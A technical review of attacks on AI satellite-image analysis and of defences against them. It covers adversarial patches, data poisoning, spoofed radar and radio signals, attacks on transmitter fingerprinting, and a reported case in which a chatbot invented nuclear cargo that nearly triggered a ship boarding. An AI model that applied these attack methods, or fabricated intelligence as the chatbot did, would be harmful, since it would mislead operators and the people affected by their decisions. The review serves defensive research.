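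None of the incidents below meets this standard, and two assessments of AI risks in space cite no case that does. Weber and Franke cite Firefly, the laboratory test with false fire data, as an attack that researchers have demonstrated. Shigol and colleagues refer to real conflicts in discussing jamming and spoofing of satellite links, and to the hack of the satellite company Viasat in discussing denial of service. For adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors, they cite research but no incidents. Neither team set out to compile incidents, so there could be a confirmed case that they do not mention.

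### The Chinese cargo ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year, after US intelligence wrongly indicated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* retells CNN's account in more detail. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined classified and public information and invented the nuclear components. The analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more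 closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and stopped the operation.

The classified information came from intercepted signals, according to *Hé lộ sự cố Mỹ suýt tấn công tàu Trung Quốc*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's version of the CNN story. It is not known what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to a request for comment.

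None of these accounts mentions a satellite image, an image-recognition network, or anyone who tampered with the data. On this evidence, the chatbot made an error without an attacker's help, and people believed it. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, an article for the national security website Lawfare, warn that the spread of AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy. A false entry planted in a cargo manifest might cause a similar alarm, but no source has reported that this happened here.

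The case is still relevant to satellite analysis because the false claim arrived in a report that looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. If an image detector reported a ship that wasn't there, the error could seem credible for the same reason. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, and that the US military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

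### Fake pictures from the Iran war

In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, the Iranian newspaper *Tehran Times* posted a "before and after" picture on X that it said showed destroyed US radar equipment at a base in Qatar. Researchers found that the picture was an AI-altered version of a 2025 Google Earth image of a different base, in Bahrain. One clue was a row of cars in identical positions in the real and altered pictures. The fake received millions of views, according to *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, an AFP report in The Straits Times.

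AFP describes another fake image that purported to show an aircraft silhouette painted on the ground and bombed by US and Israeli jets. The coordinates in the image were gibberish, and AFP detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's image generators add. After an attack on Niamey airport in Niger, other images appeared to show the civilian terminal on fire. The satellite company Vantor compared them with its own images and concluded that they were fake.

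These pictures were aimed at people, and AFP does not mention any neural network that analysed them. The number of views does not show how many viewers believed them. A network that detects bomb damage might also have reported damage in the *Tehran Times* picture, but it would have correctly described a false scene. An operator who receives images directly from a satellite would not normally process pictures from social media, although a program that collects images from the internet might.

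### The dispute over Google Earth

On 30 July 2026, Google added a feature to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a place and type a description to generate an altered satellite picture of it. Journalists, human rights advocates and analysts who work with public images objected strongly. One critic told NPR that the opportunities for abuse were "literally boundless" (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google adds AI to satellite images*).

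Google replied that every picture carried a SynthID watermark that users could check, and that it blocked harmful topics. Matt Korda disputes both claims in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026). He writes that researchers quickly disproved the watermark claim and within hours had generated images of bomb craters, fires and crowds of refugees. Korda created a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one. On 31 July, Google announced it was temporarily withdrawing the feature while it worked on stronger safeguards.

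These critics made the pictures openly to test the feature, so the dispute is not a case of a fake deceiving a person or a machine. Korda doubts that such pictures alone would start wars or influence the choice of military targets. He worries more about panic and public opinion. For example, a government accused of bombing a school could publish a fake image suggesting there were tunnels underneath.

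A reliable watermark would help with this problem but not with adversarial examples. A genuine satellite image with a small perturbation does not come from Google's generator, so it would have no watermark.

### Radar interference and decoys

A strong radio signal at a radar's frequency can cover part of a SAR image with bright streaks. This may hide a ship or cause a network to make mistakes, but an analyst who recognises the streaks knows that the image is damaged. A more capable transmitter records the radar's pulses and sends back altered copies, which can add false objects or hide real ones. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues conclude in a 2022 report for the US research organisation RAND, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, that these copies could fool both people and networks. They see no reason for an attacker with such equipment to use a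 signal that fools only the network.

A decoy, such as a convincing dummy tank, can deceive both human analysts and neural networks. Reports of radar interference or dummy vehicles are therefore not evidence of adversarial examples unless someone designed the signal or object to exploit a network.

| Event | Machine deceived? | People deceived? |
|---|---|---|
| Near-boarding of the Chinese ship | The chatbot made an error; no deception reported | Yes, by the chatbot's answer |
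| *Tehran Times* picture | None reported | Probably some of its viewers |
| Pictures of the aircraft silhouette and Niamey airport | None reported | Possibly |
| Pictures made to test Google's feature | None reported | None reported |
| Radar interference that leaves streaks | It may err, but no false scene is presented | Not if they recognise the streaks |
| Successful false radar echoes | Yes | Yes |
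| Successful decoy | Yes | Yes |

### RAND's case against the threat

The RAND team imagined US forces searching for a valuable object with cameras, SAR and intercepted signals while an opponent tried to hide it. The team concluded that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. They judged that such attacks require too much knowledge and are too hard to carry out, and that cheaper methods often work better.

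An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives only weak support for the point that an attacker's knowledge of the network matters. They trained a small network on the CIFAR-10 photographs and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 8% when the attacker had the weights. It still fell to 18% when the attacker had neither the weights nor the training data and guessed the network's design wrongly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may be so uniform that an attacker can easily build a similar network. A satellite detector with private training data could be harder to imitate.

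The evidence on physical patches is stronger but not independent of the field trials described earlier, because RAND's test with a Jeep appears to be the one that Hartnett's team published separately. At an altitude of about 100 feet (30 metres), the patches made two detectors report the Jeep as two objects, but the effect disappeared higher up. Hartnett's paper reports no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The two results are compatible because splitting the Jeep into two detections does not hide it.

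The RAND team estimates that a patch would need to be at least as large as a football field to work from a great distance. This roughly matches the patch in Hartnett's satellite images, which represented 48 metres of ground, about the width of an American football field. The estimate applies to patches of this kind and is not a minimum for every possible design.

RAND's argument about video does not apply to most satellites. If a patch fools a detector in 99% of frames, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames per second, often enough to track it. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, which is doubtful because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the patch worked equally well on images from a satellite that takes one usable picture a day, the detector would find the vehicle only once every 100 days on average.

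For radar, the team simulated a corner reflector about 30 centimetres wide at the centre of each vehicle. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32%, but retraining with the reflectors present restored it to 56%. They argue that a reflector is a poor way to hide because it also draws attention to the spot. But they retrained the detector on the same centred arrangement they tested, and searched for the best positions of several reflectors on only a few images, so their result does not cover arrangements like those that Lemeire's team later optimised.

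The team's direct comparison of adversarial and simpler methods used audio instead of images. A speaker-recognition network identified 82% of voices correctly. An adversarial perturbation lowered this to 70%, static to 56%, and a lower sampling rate to 32%. This supports the view that simple changes can do more damage, but the adversarial attack had been designed for speech transcription. The team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the original results were cherry-picked.

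The report leaves out two important kinds of attack. It excludes decoys because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference. It excludes changes to stored or transmitted data because an attacker would first have to break into the computer system, and could then do more destructive things. An intruder might still prefer a subtle change, since deleting an archive would reveal the break-in. RAND's conclusion is therefore good evidence that printed patches are not an easy way to hide from satellites, but it does not cover attacks that edit image files, which work best in the laboratory.

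### Ordinary break-ins

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) raises doubts similar to RAND's, arguing that academic attacks often ignore operational conditions and may fail in practice. It also argues that someone who already has access to a computer system will often find ordinary cyberattacks on the AI software more practical than calculated perturbations. Its citations for the first point include a 2022 work by Zhang and co-workers that may be the RAND report, so the agreement may not be fully independent.

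The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing for the US Air Force, describes strong cyber defence as the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. It recommends that testers also attack the AI component directly, but says they cannot test for every possible weakness.

### Telespazio's call for risk analysis

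Weber and Franke, of the space company Telespazio's German branch, argued in 2024 that AI in space needs rigorous risk analysis because the usual threat catalogues leave gaps. At the time, neither MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of cyberattack methods, nor ESA's version for space included any methods specific to AI. The Aerospace Corporation's SPARTA catalogue explicitly covered only two kinds of attacks on AI, the poisoning of training data and sensor spoofing. Weber and Franke did not estimate how often attacks succeed.

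In their own preliminary analysis, they match eight sources of threat, including state-sponsored actors and human error, with six uses of AI. For satellite images, they list misclassification through adversarial examples as a risk and consider professional hackers, state-sponsored actors and compromised insiders the likely sources. Their main example is an image that appears to show something different after software shrinks it for a network. The risk is greater for systems that shrink large pictures than for those that cut a satellite tile into full-resolution windows.

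The analysis also shows that a general list can easily miss a risk in a particular application. Weber and Franke assign sensor spoofing only to programs that analyse telemetry. Yet their example, Firefly, targets the detection of forest fires, which they class as image analysis. They also describe Firefly as a transmission to a ground station, which Salkield's team did not test. These errors suggest that an analysis of each application should trace the actual path of the data and check what each experiment did, but they do not weaken the case for analysing applications separately.

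### Ben-Gurion University's scores

Shigol and colleagues, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, tried to put numbers on the risks. They used a method called FRAME, which combines how feasible an attack is, the success rates that researchers have published, and the likely harm. A questionnaire guided by a language model collects details of the system. For satellites, the team added weights that reflect how exposed a system is:

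| Feature | Weights for attack feasibility |
|---|---|
| Location of the model | User equipment 1.0, ground systems 0.7, satellite payload 0.4, satellite's core systems 0.1 |
| Orbit | Low 1.0, medium 0.8, geostationary 0.7 |
| Operator | Private or research 0.8, commercial 0.5, government 0.2 |

The team describes these weights as heuristic, not measured probabilities. For example, a weight of 0.5 for a commercial satellite's operator does not mean that a model on the satellite has a 50% chance of being attacked.

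One poisoning attack was among the top risks in four of the five applications and had an average score of 8.42. An evasion attack, which alters the input to a trained model, was among the top risks in two and averaged 7.99. The applications were jamming avoidance, radio beam steering, frequency allocation, anomaly detection in communications traffic and satellite health monitoring. None analysed images, so neither score is an estimate of the risk to a ship or cloud detector.

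The gap of 0.43 between the average scores for poisoning and evasion may also come entirely from the choice of applications, because each average covers a different set. Average scores for attacks on integrity, meaning the correctness of a system's data and answers, ranged from 6.97 for anti-jamming to 9.03 for directing beams, a spread almost five times as large as that gap. The paper's abstract singles out anti-jamming and telemetry-based fault detection as especially vulnerable, although these two applications had the lowest integrity scores.

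Shigol's team varied the weights to test how much the results depended on them, and integrity attacks such as poisoning remained the top threat. This is evidence that the ranking is robust only if changing a weight can reorder the attacks. An orbit weight presumably raises or lowers the feasibility of all attacks on a satellite together, so changing it would do little to reorder them.

Both scored attacks also assume that the attacker can query the model, which outsiders often cannot do with satellite image systems. In the paper's threat table, adversarial attacks have low or no relevance to object detection, while sensor spoofing has high relevance. But the text describes object-detection models as vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, so the paper does not clearly rank the two threats for operators of these models.

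The researchers write that the repeated appearance of poisoning and evasion shows that manipulation is a feasible threat, not just a theoretical one. The scores cannot show this, because they partly reflect published success rates and the researchers' own assumptions. They are more useful as a reason to examine how a system collects its training data, and RAND's study of camouflage provides little information about that.

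### Failures that nobody reports

A successful attack may never become public because nobody notices it, especially if people check only the objects the network reports, as in RAND's imagined search. Zhang and colleagues write that how long it takes to discover an attack depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often people make spot checks. The officials in the Chinese ship case had a reason to look again because they were about to board the ship. They would not have had that reason if they had been told that no suspicious ship was present.

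A miss caused by an attack can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors. Planet's aircraft detector misses about 22 of every 100 real aircraft in the size range it reports on. If an attacker hid one more, the count would rise to about 23, but chance alone typically moves it by about four in either direction, so the extra miss would not show up in the totals.

Even an operator who discovers an attack may keep quiet, because the images are classified or because publicity would help other attackers. The ship error became public only through anonymous sources, months after it happened. In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held an expert workshop on weaknesses in AI systems, which covered barriers to sharing accurate information about them (CSET, 2023).

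These are good reasons not to treat a lack of reports as proof of safety, but they are not evidence of hidden attacks, since operators who had never been attacked would also have nothing to report. If each successful attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, ten attacks would all stay secret about 60% of the time, and a hundred about 0.6% of the time. A lack of reports would then be weak evidence against a few attacks and stronger evidence against many, but nobody knows whether 5% is close to the true figure.

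Operators can learn more by having people re-examine a random sample of the images in which a detector found nothing. If 300 such images contained no missed objects, the operator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all such images contain one. A sample this size would reveal a common failure, but would almost certainly miss an attack that hid one ship in 100,000 images.

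## Tests of hardened models and ensembles

Checking a sample of images by hand can reveal missed objects only after the satellite has taken the pictures. Developers can also try to prevent wrong answers by training a network on attacked images or by combining several networks. Researchers have measured clear gains from both methods, but mostly on images from aircraft, drones or fixed cameras, and often against attackers who do not react to the defence.

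### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training gives a network altered images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as

minimise, over θ, the average of [the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in S].

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem described earlier. The minimisation is ordinary training on the altered images. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so developers approximate it with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD).

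*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* applies adversarial training to hyperspectral classifiers. In each training step, the program takes 128 samples and alters each with five gradient steps of 2/255, limiting the total change to 8/255. It then computes the network's loss on the altered samples against the correct labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The next training step needs new adversarial examples because the weights have changed.

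The linear ship detector shows what such a step does. With 13 bands and a budget of 1/255, the attack lowered the probability of "ship" from 0.88 to 0.21. Training on that altered picture changes each weight to

new wᵢ = wᵢ + η · (1 − p) · (xᵢ − ε · sign(wᵢ)),

where η is the learning rate and p is the probability of "ship" for the altered picture. The factor 1 − p is 0.79, compared with 0.12 for the unaltered picture, so the network learns over six times as much from the altered one. The term xᵢ strengthens the evidence for a ship, as in ordinary training. The term with ε pulls every weight towards zero by the same small amount, so weights that carry little real evidence fade. The attack relied on many such weights.

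Each gradient step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Adversarial training with a five-step attack takes six gradient steps per weight update, five for the attack and one for the weights, so 100 rounds take about as much computation as 600 ordinary rounds. With a one-step attack, each update takes two gradient steps. *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a "free" version that avoids the extra computation of making adversarial examples by reusing gradients from the weight updates.

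### Gains and losses in accuracy

The hyperspectral team trained the network ResNet-18 on four datasets, using both the five-step and the one-step attack. They then tested it with 50-step PGD and AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Five-step training, unaltered | Five-step, PGD | Five-step, AutoAttack | One-step training, unaltered | One-step, AutoAttack |
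|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia | 97.1 | 75.3 | 72.9 | 93.4 | 58.1 |
| Salinas | 87.2 | 86.4 | Not run | 86.6 | Not run |
| Houston | 92.5 | 34.2 | 27.5 | 93.5 | 14.2 |
| Washington | 88.1 | 77.9 | 77.8 | 85.3 | 54.3 |

The one-step version saves about two thirds of the computing but loses 13 to 23 percentage points under AutoAttack.

These results do not include a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, so they cannot show how much adversarial training helped. The team made that comparison for six other networks, all designed to resist attacks. Across the 24 combinations of network and dataset, adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD by about 9 points on average. Accuracy on unaltered data changed by less than 2 points in either direction. The improvement under attack was modest, and the weakest network still classified only 15% of attacked samples correctly on Salinas.

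Other studies report greater drawbacks. Xu and colleagues write that adversarial training significantly lowers accuracy on ordinary test data and needs labelled images. *Robust Representation Learning Based on Deep Mutual Information for Scene Classification* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off in most current defences. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust models for ImageNet's everyday photographs classified 50% to 84% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 93.6% for the reference model. A substantial gap remained when they were compared with ordinary models of the same design. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 4, the robust models scored 26% to 64%.

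This drawback may not show up in the hyperspectral datasets because each covers a single area, so test pixels probably closely resemble training pixels. For object detection, *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness* (2025) reports much higher precision under PGD attacks on the remote-sensing dataset DIOR, while accuracy on unaltered images remains high.

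Adversarial training can also leave a network's errors concentrated in one class. In the Pavia data, that class was "meadows", and a disproportionate share of the errors were bare soil misclassified as meadows. The team did not see this in EuroSAT's Sentinel-2 images. They suspect that attacks make the spectra of different classes more alike, and they changed the loss to give more weight to classes with similar spectra and to rare classes. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 77.8% to 89.5% on the Washington data, but only from 27.5% to 31.6% on the Houston data.

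### Attacks designed against the defence

A defence may look strong only because the attack was weak, unless researchers test it with an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account. Any attack may miss the most damaging perturbation within the allowed limit, so the accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on the network's worst-case accuracy.

On Houston data, the network with five-step training was 83.9% accurate under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for very small changes, but only 34.2% accurate under PGD and 27.5% under AutoAttack. Testing with Carlini–Wagner alone would have made the network seem much more robust than it was. An earlier method, remote sensing adversarial training, was more accurate on unaltered Houston data, at 95.8% compared with 92.5%, but its accuracy fell to 3.6% under AutoAttack.

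Choosing a different network is not a reliable defence either. When Mei and colleagues tested classifiers on AID, a vision transformer resisted the Carlini–Wagner attack best and ResNeXt-50 resisted PGD best, but no classifier reached even 0.05% accuracy under AutoAttack. Among detectors, YOLOv5 ranked first on unaltered images but fell outside the top five under two of four attacks.

Some defences block an attacker's calculations without removing the weakness. Suppose an operator rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 10 before passing it to the network. Values of 47 and 48 both become 50, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero, which gives a standard gradient attack no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if that step left the values unchanged, then check the result with the rounding in place. Wang,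 Lau and colleagues (2026) note in *ARMOR* that attackers have already broken JPEG compression, a defence that also rounds values, when they knew it was in use.

### ARMOR and the shortage of labelled images

ARMOR is a training method that protects aerial car detectors against patches when few labelled images are available. Aerial footage is plentiful, but camera angle, height and lighting differ between sites, so someone must label new images by hand for each one. Wang's team had fewer than 1,000 images from each of its two sites, compared with 60,000 small images in CIFAR-10. The team found that adversarial training on so few images was unstable and gave bad results in every setting.

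ARMOR is based on the idea that realistic pictures are only a small part of all possible pixel combinations, and that a detector should rely on features that matter within that part. Earlier methods represented that part with a generative model, which needs about 10,000 training images. ARMOR instead uses the boxes that people have already drawn around the cars.

Training has three phases:

1. The detector trains on ordinary pictures from the site.
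2. The program blackens everything outside the boxes and puts a patch of random pixels in the middle of each car. The detector has to recognise the car from what remains.
3. The program mixes the full pictures back in, because a detector trained only on blackened ones can learn to report anything that is not black.

The team also made ten copies of each picture with simulated weather. They used YOLOv3 and the side street from Du's field trial of printed patches, with 780 pictures for training and 63 for testing.

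Both simulated attackers put one patch on a car's roof. The first had the original detector and the site's training pictures but did not know the defence. The second also had the defended detector's weights and knew how the team had trained it. The table shows the average objectness score for real cars and the average precision (AP), which also reflects false detections.

| Detector | Score, no patch | Score, attacker unaware of defence | Score, attacker aware of defence | AP, aware attacker |
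|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on the site | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Trained on the site, with weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| With random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| With blackened backgrounds as well | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| With the mixed phase as well (ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Blackening the background gave the largest gain against the informed attacker but caused many false detections, which the mixed phase then removed. Wang and colleagues also tested four other defences, including image compression and programs that search for patches, which scored 0.31 to 0.48 against the first attacker and 0.14 to 0.30 against the second. For these four, the second attacker's patch targeted only the underlying detector, so a fully adaptive attack might have lowered the scores further.

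The average score of 0.62 is above the usual detection threshold of 0.5, but scores vary from car to car with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the scores follow a bell curve, the detector would miss about 27% of the cars. The team also tried five changes to the informed attack, one at a time. Starting the search from a random pattern lowered the average to 0.48, below the threshold. An attacker who combined the changes could probably lower the scores further.

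At a second site, a car park filmed from a drone, ARMOR scored 0.71 against the informed attacker, compared with 0.43 for ordinary training on the site. With a printed patch on a real car in the side street, the scores were 0.75 and 0.38. The attacker who made that patch did not know the defence, so nobody has tested ARMOR outdoors against an adaptive attack.

ARMOR can also make a detector worse at finding unaltered cars in unfamiliar conditions. In a test on three palm-sized toy cars blurred by motion, with no patch present, the detector scored 0.65 with ARMOR and 0.95 with ordinary training. Wang and colleagues suspect that blur harms ARMOR more because it relies heavily on the appearance of the car itself. They did not test satellite images, but this matters there because a car may fill only 90 pixels and its surroundings may help a detector recognise it.

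### How much a second and third opinion helps

An ensemble combines the answers of several networks, for example by majority vote. Suppose three ship detectors each give a wrong answer on 20% of attacked pictures. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

so the majority is wrong on 10.4% of the pictures. If all three always fail on the same pictures, it is wrong on 20%, and two of the networks add nothing. The vote can even be worse than one network. If failures always come in pairs, with each pair failing on 10% of the pictures, each network still fails on 20% but the majority fails on 30%.

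Adversarial examples that transfer between models can make the members of an ensemble fail together. If an attacker has the weights of one member of a three-model ensemble and can always fool it, the majority is wrong whenever at least one of the other two also fails. If a perturbation transfers to each of them independently with probability *t*, the chance of a wrong majority is 1 − (1 − *t*)². Ma's artificial clouds transferred at rates between 25% and 56% on UCM, which would give a wrong majority on 44% to 81% of pictures. Liu's team measured an average transfer rate of 90.4% for aircraft, which would give a wrong majority on 99%. These estimates treat any two wrong answers as a wrong majority, which is exact when the only answers are "ship" and "no ship". With more classes, the wrong members might disagree.

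*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) tries to encourage such disagreement by rewarding the members during training for giving different scores to the wrong classes. If one network ranks "iceberg" second for a ship and another ranks "pier" second, a perturbation that pushes the first network towards "iceberg" is less likely to do the same to the other.

Another approach is to combine different kinds of networks. *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement of UAV-Oriented Automatic Image Recognition* (2023) averages the class probabilities of three convolutional ResNets and three vision transformers. A convolutional network examines small neighbourhoods of pixels, while a vision transformer divides the image into squares and compares them all. The team found that adversarial examples made for ResNet-18 fooled transformers much less often, and vice versa.

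They tested the ensemble on UCM, AID and two sets of radar images, MSTAR's vehicles and a small collection of ships from the Gaofen-3 satellite. They made adversarial examples for ResNet-18 with six attacks and counted every wrong answer on the test pictures as an attack success, including errors the ensemble would have made anyway. The success rate stayed below 30% in 15 of the 24 combinations of attack and dataset. The lowest rate was 9.52%, for the fast gradient sign method on UCM. When the examples were made for a transformer instead, the rate stayed below 30% in 14 of 24 combinations.

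The team considers this about as good as adversarial training, with no need for retraining. Results on the radar images were generally weaker. In one case, the DeepFool attack on MSTAR, the ensemble did worse than the transformer alone.

However, each attack targeted a single network with one sixth of the vote. Even if an attack on ResNet-18 also fooled the other two ResNets, the three transformers could offset their votes. An adaptive attacker with all the weights would compute the gradient of the ensemble's average output and attack all six networks at once. The study does not include this attack, so the reported success rates apply to an intruder who has stolen one model or guessed its design.

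All six members were trained on the same images, so the study does not show whether different training data would help. Training each member on separate data is sensible in principle, especially against poisoning, but it would leave each with fewer labelled images.

Giving the members of an ensemble different spectral bands could make painted patterns less effective, since one paint would have to mislead every member. The closest evidence is Du's 13-band cloud detector, which largely resisted the painted square but was a single network. Networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ in how much they use infrared, so an operator should check that a member given an extra band relies on it.

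### What a certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate proves that no perturbation within a set limit can change the answer. For the linear ship detector with 13 bands, a budget of ε lowers the score by at most 852 × ε. A picture with a score of 2.0 is therefore still classified as a "ship" for any budget below 2.0/852, or about 0.6 of a brightness step.

Large networks rarely allow such a direct calculation. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning class would appear in at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, with *p* above one half, then the answer stays the same for every perturbation with

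√(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) < σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*).

The left side is the overall size of the perturbation. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the area to its left.

The operator cannot test all possible noise and so estimates *p* from a sample. If the network labels 300 out of 300 noisy copies "ship", the operator can be 95% confident that *p* is at least 0.99. With σ at 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the certificate then covers perturbations up to size 0.58.

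If an attacker changes every value equally in a three-band image of 256 by 256 pixels, the certificate's limit allows a change of only 0.0013 per value, a third of a brightness step. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels that changes each value by half the full range has a size of 13.9, about 24 times the limit. The certificate covers a change of half the full range in only one band of one pixel.

The guarantee also applies only to changes from the picture the network receives. If a decoy or a false transmission supplies that picture, the certificate shows that the network's answer to the false scene is stable, but that answer may still be wrong.

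Wang's team tested a form of smoothing for detectors and found that it performed poorly against patches. The average score fell from 0.91 without a patch to 0.46 with a patch of random pixels. They mention another method, ObjectSeeker, which offers certificates against patches, but report that it fails against large or multiple patches.

### Computing on board

Adversarial training and ARMOR require extra computing on the ground. They change the network's weights but not its size, so the finished network needs no more computing in orbit than an ordinary one. Ensembles and smoothing require extra computing for every image.

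| Method | Extra training | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, five steps | About six times the ordinary cost | 1 |
| Adversarial training, one step | About twice the ordinary cost | 1 |
| ARMOR | Two more phases, with no attack to calculate | 1 |
| Ensemble of six | Six networks to train | 6, one for each network |
| Randomised smoothing | None required, though training with noise helps | Hundreds to thousands |

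Smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies of each window would require about 1.85 million network runs for a Sentinel-2 tile cut into about 1,850 windows. Wang and colleagues therefore call the method impractical.

The 2023 ensemble ran on a server with a powerful graphics card. Its developers accept that the largest members are less suitable for small devices and suggest using lighter networks, but they leave tests on such devices to future work.

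ARMOR comes closer to the limits of on-board computers because Wang and colleagues also trained YOLOv11n, a detector that takes up 5 megabytes, compared with 241 for YOLOv3. Against a patch designed on YOLOv3, YOLOv11n scored 0.68 with ARMOR and 0.55 with ordinary training on the site. The researchers did not test YOLOv11n against a patch designed for it, and they report no measurements of speed or power use on a drone's or satellite's computer.

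## Tests of input checks and anomaly monitoring

Hardened networks and ensembles still produce an output when the input image is false. Operators can also use input validation, which checks the origin, format and physical plausibility of data before a model uses them. Anomaly monitoring looks for unusual patterns in inputs, internal activity or outputs. Each check covers only some signs of an attack, so one can miss an attack that another detects.

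| Question | Checks | Example of an attack that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the data come from the satellite? | Cryptographic authentication, signal timing, transmitter fingerprints | A decoy on the ground |
| Is the data physically plausible? | Ranges, geometry, spectra | A small edit to a genuine picture |
| Does another source agree? | Other receivers, dates and sensors | A decoy that stays in place and also reflects radar |
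| Is the input or the network's behaviour unusual? | Autoencoders, other detectors, input cleaning | A perturbation designed to pass the detector |

### Did the data come from the satellite?

Cryptographic authentication is the strongest check on origin. The satellite uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from each block of data and sends the tag with the block. The receiver checks the tag with a matching key and rejects the block if the tag is invalid. An attacker without the key has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of guessing a 128-bit tag. The tag must also cover a timestamp or counter; otherwise, an attacker could record a genuine block and resend it later.

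Salkield and colleagues call authentication the ultimate countermeasure to the kind of attack they examined in Firefly, their laboratory test with false fire data. They explain that some new satellites still lack it because fast cryptographic hardware is expensive, uses power and has to survive in space. Cryptography also fails if the keys leak, and they describe a South Korean weather satellite whose keys had leaked onto the weather agency's website.

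A valid authentication tag shows only that someone with the key produced it. Authenticated data can still mislead, because the satellite will sign an accurate picture of a dummy tank or false data from its own computer. *Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats* (Fayyaz, Yang and El-Khatib, 2026), a review of security on very small satellites, describes a demonstration against ESA's OPS-SAT in which malicious software made the camera program return pictures the attacker had chosen.

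Sentinel-2's ground software changes the pixel values when it corrects and maps an image, so a tag made in orbit would not match the image that users receive. The operator would have to check the satellite's tag before processing, then sign the finished image with another key. Customers would also have to check that signature just before they run a network on the image, or an intruder could still edit the copy on their server without being detected.

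Salkield and colleagues also propose timing checks, which need no change to the satellite. Suppose a satellite is 700 kilometres directly above one ground station, and a second station is 500 kilometres away from the first. The signal travels about 160 kilometres further to the second station and arrives there about 0.53 milliseconds later. The operator can compare this expected delay with the measured one. If an attacker transmitted a false signal beside one station without matching the timing, the measured delay would be wrong, but an attacker who knows the orbit could time the signal to fit. The Firefly study did not test this method.

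### Attacks on transmitter fingerprints

Every radio transmitter slightly distorts its signal in its own way because of small differences between components. Transmitter fingerprinting uses these distortions to recognise the sender, so a ground station can use it with old satellites that have no cryptography. However, it usually relies on a neural network, which an attacker can also target.

In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) attacked SatIQ, an earlier fingerprinting system for Iridium, a constellation of 66 communication satellites. SatIQ uses a neural network to condense the start of each message into a fingerprint, and accepts the message if the fingerprint is close enough to a stored example from the same transmitter. The team used public recordings of 1.7 million messages. For tests that needed an attacker's radio, they connected two radios by cable, usually through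 a device that imitates the signal's path through the air.

One attack adds a weak jamming signal calculated to push the fingerprints of genuine messages away from the stored examples. Ordinary noise needed about half the power of the satellite's signal to make SatIQ reject half of the genuine messages. The calculated signal needed between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of that power. If an operator automatically discarded every rejected message, an attacker could therefore cause data loss with little power.

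Another attack poisons the stored examples. SatIQ replaces an example when a new message is close enough to be accepted but differs by more than a set amount. An attacker can use this rule to move the example gradually towards the fingerprint of a different transmitter. If the two fingerprints are 0.9 apart and each false message moves the example at least 0.1 closer, the attacker needs at most eight messages. In the tests, the attack took more steps as the acceptance limits became stricter, and it failed once they were strict enough. The attacker needs the network's weights, the stored examples and a way to insert messages. Smailes and colleagues suggest that operators decide when to update the examples, or pick each new example at random from recent messages.

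The third attack is meant to hide the fingerprint of the attacker's own radio. The team trained two networks against each other as a generative adversarial network (GAN). The generator altered messages before the radio sent them, and the discriminator was trained to distinguish the results from genuine messages. The table shows SatIQ's equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equal shares of messages. Guessing would give 50%.

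| Simulated path | Plain replay of genuine messages | Replay altered by the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Cable only | 39.1% | 41.9% |
| Open country, clear view | 26.4% | 39.8% |
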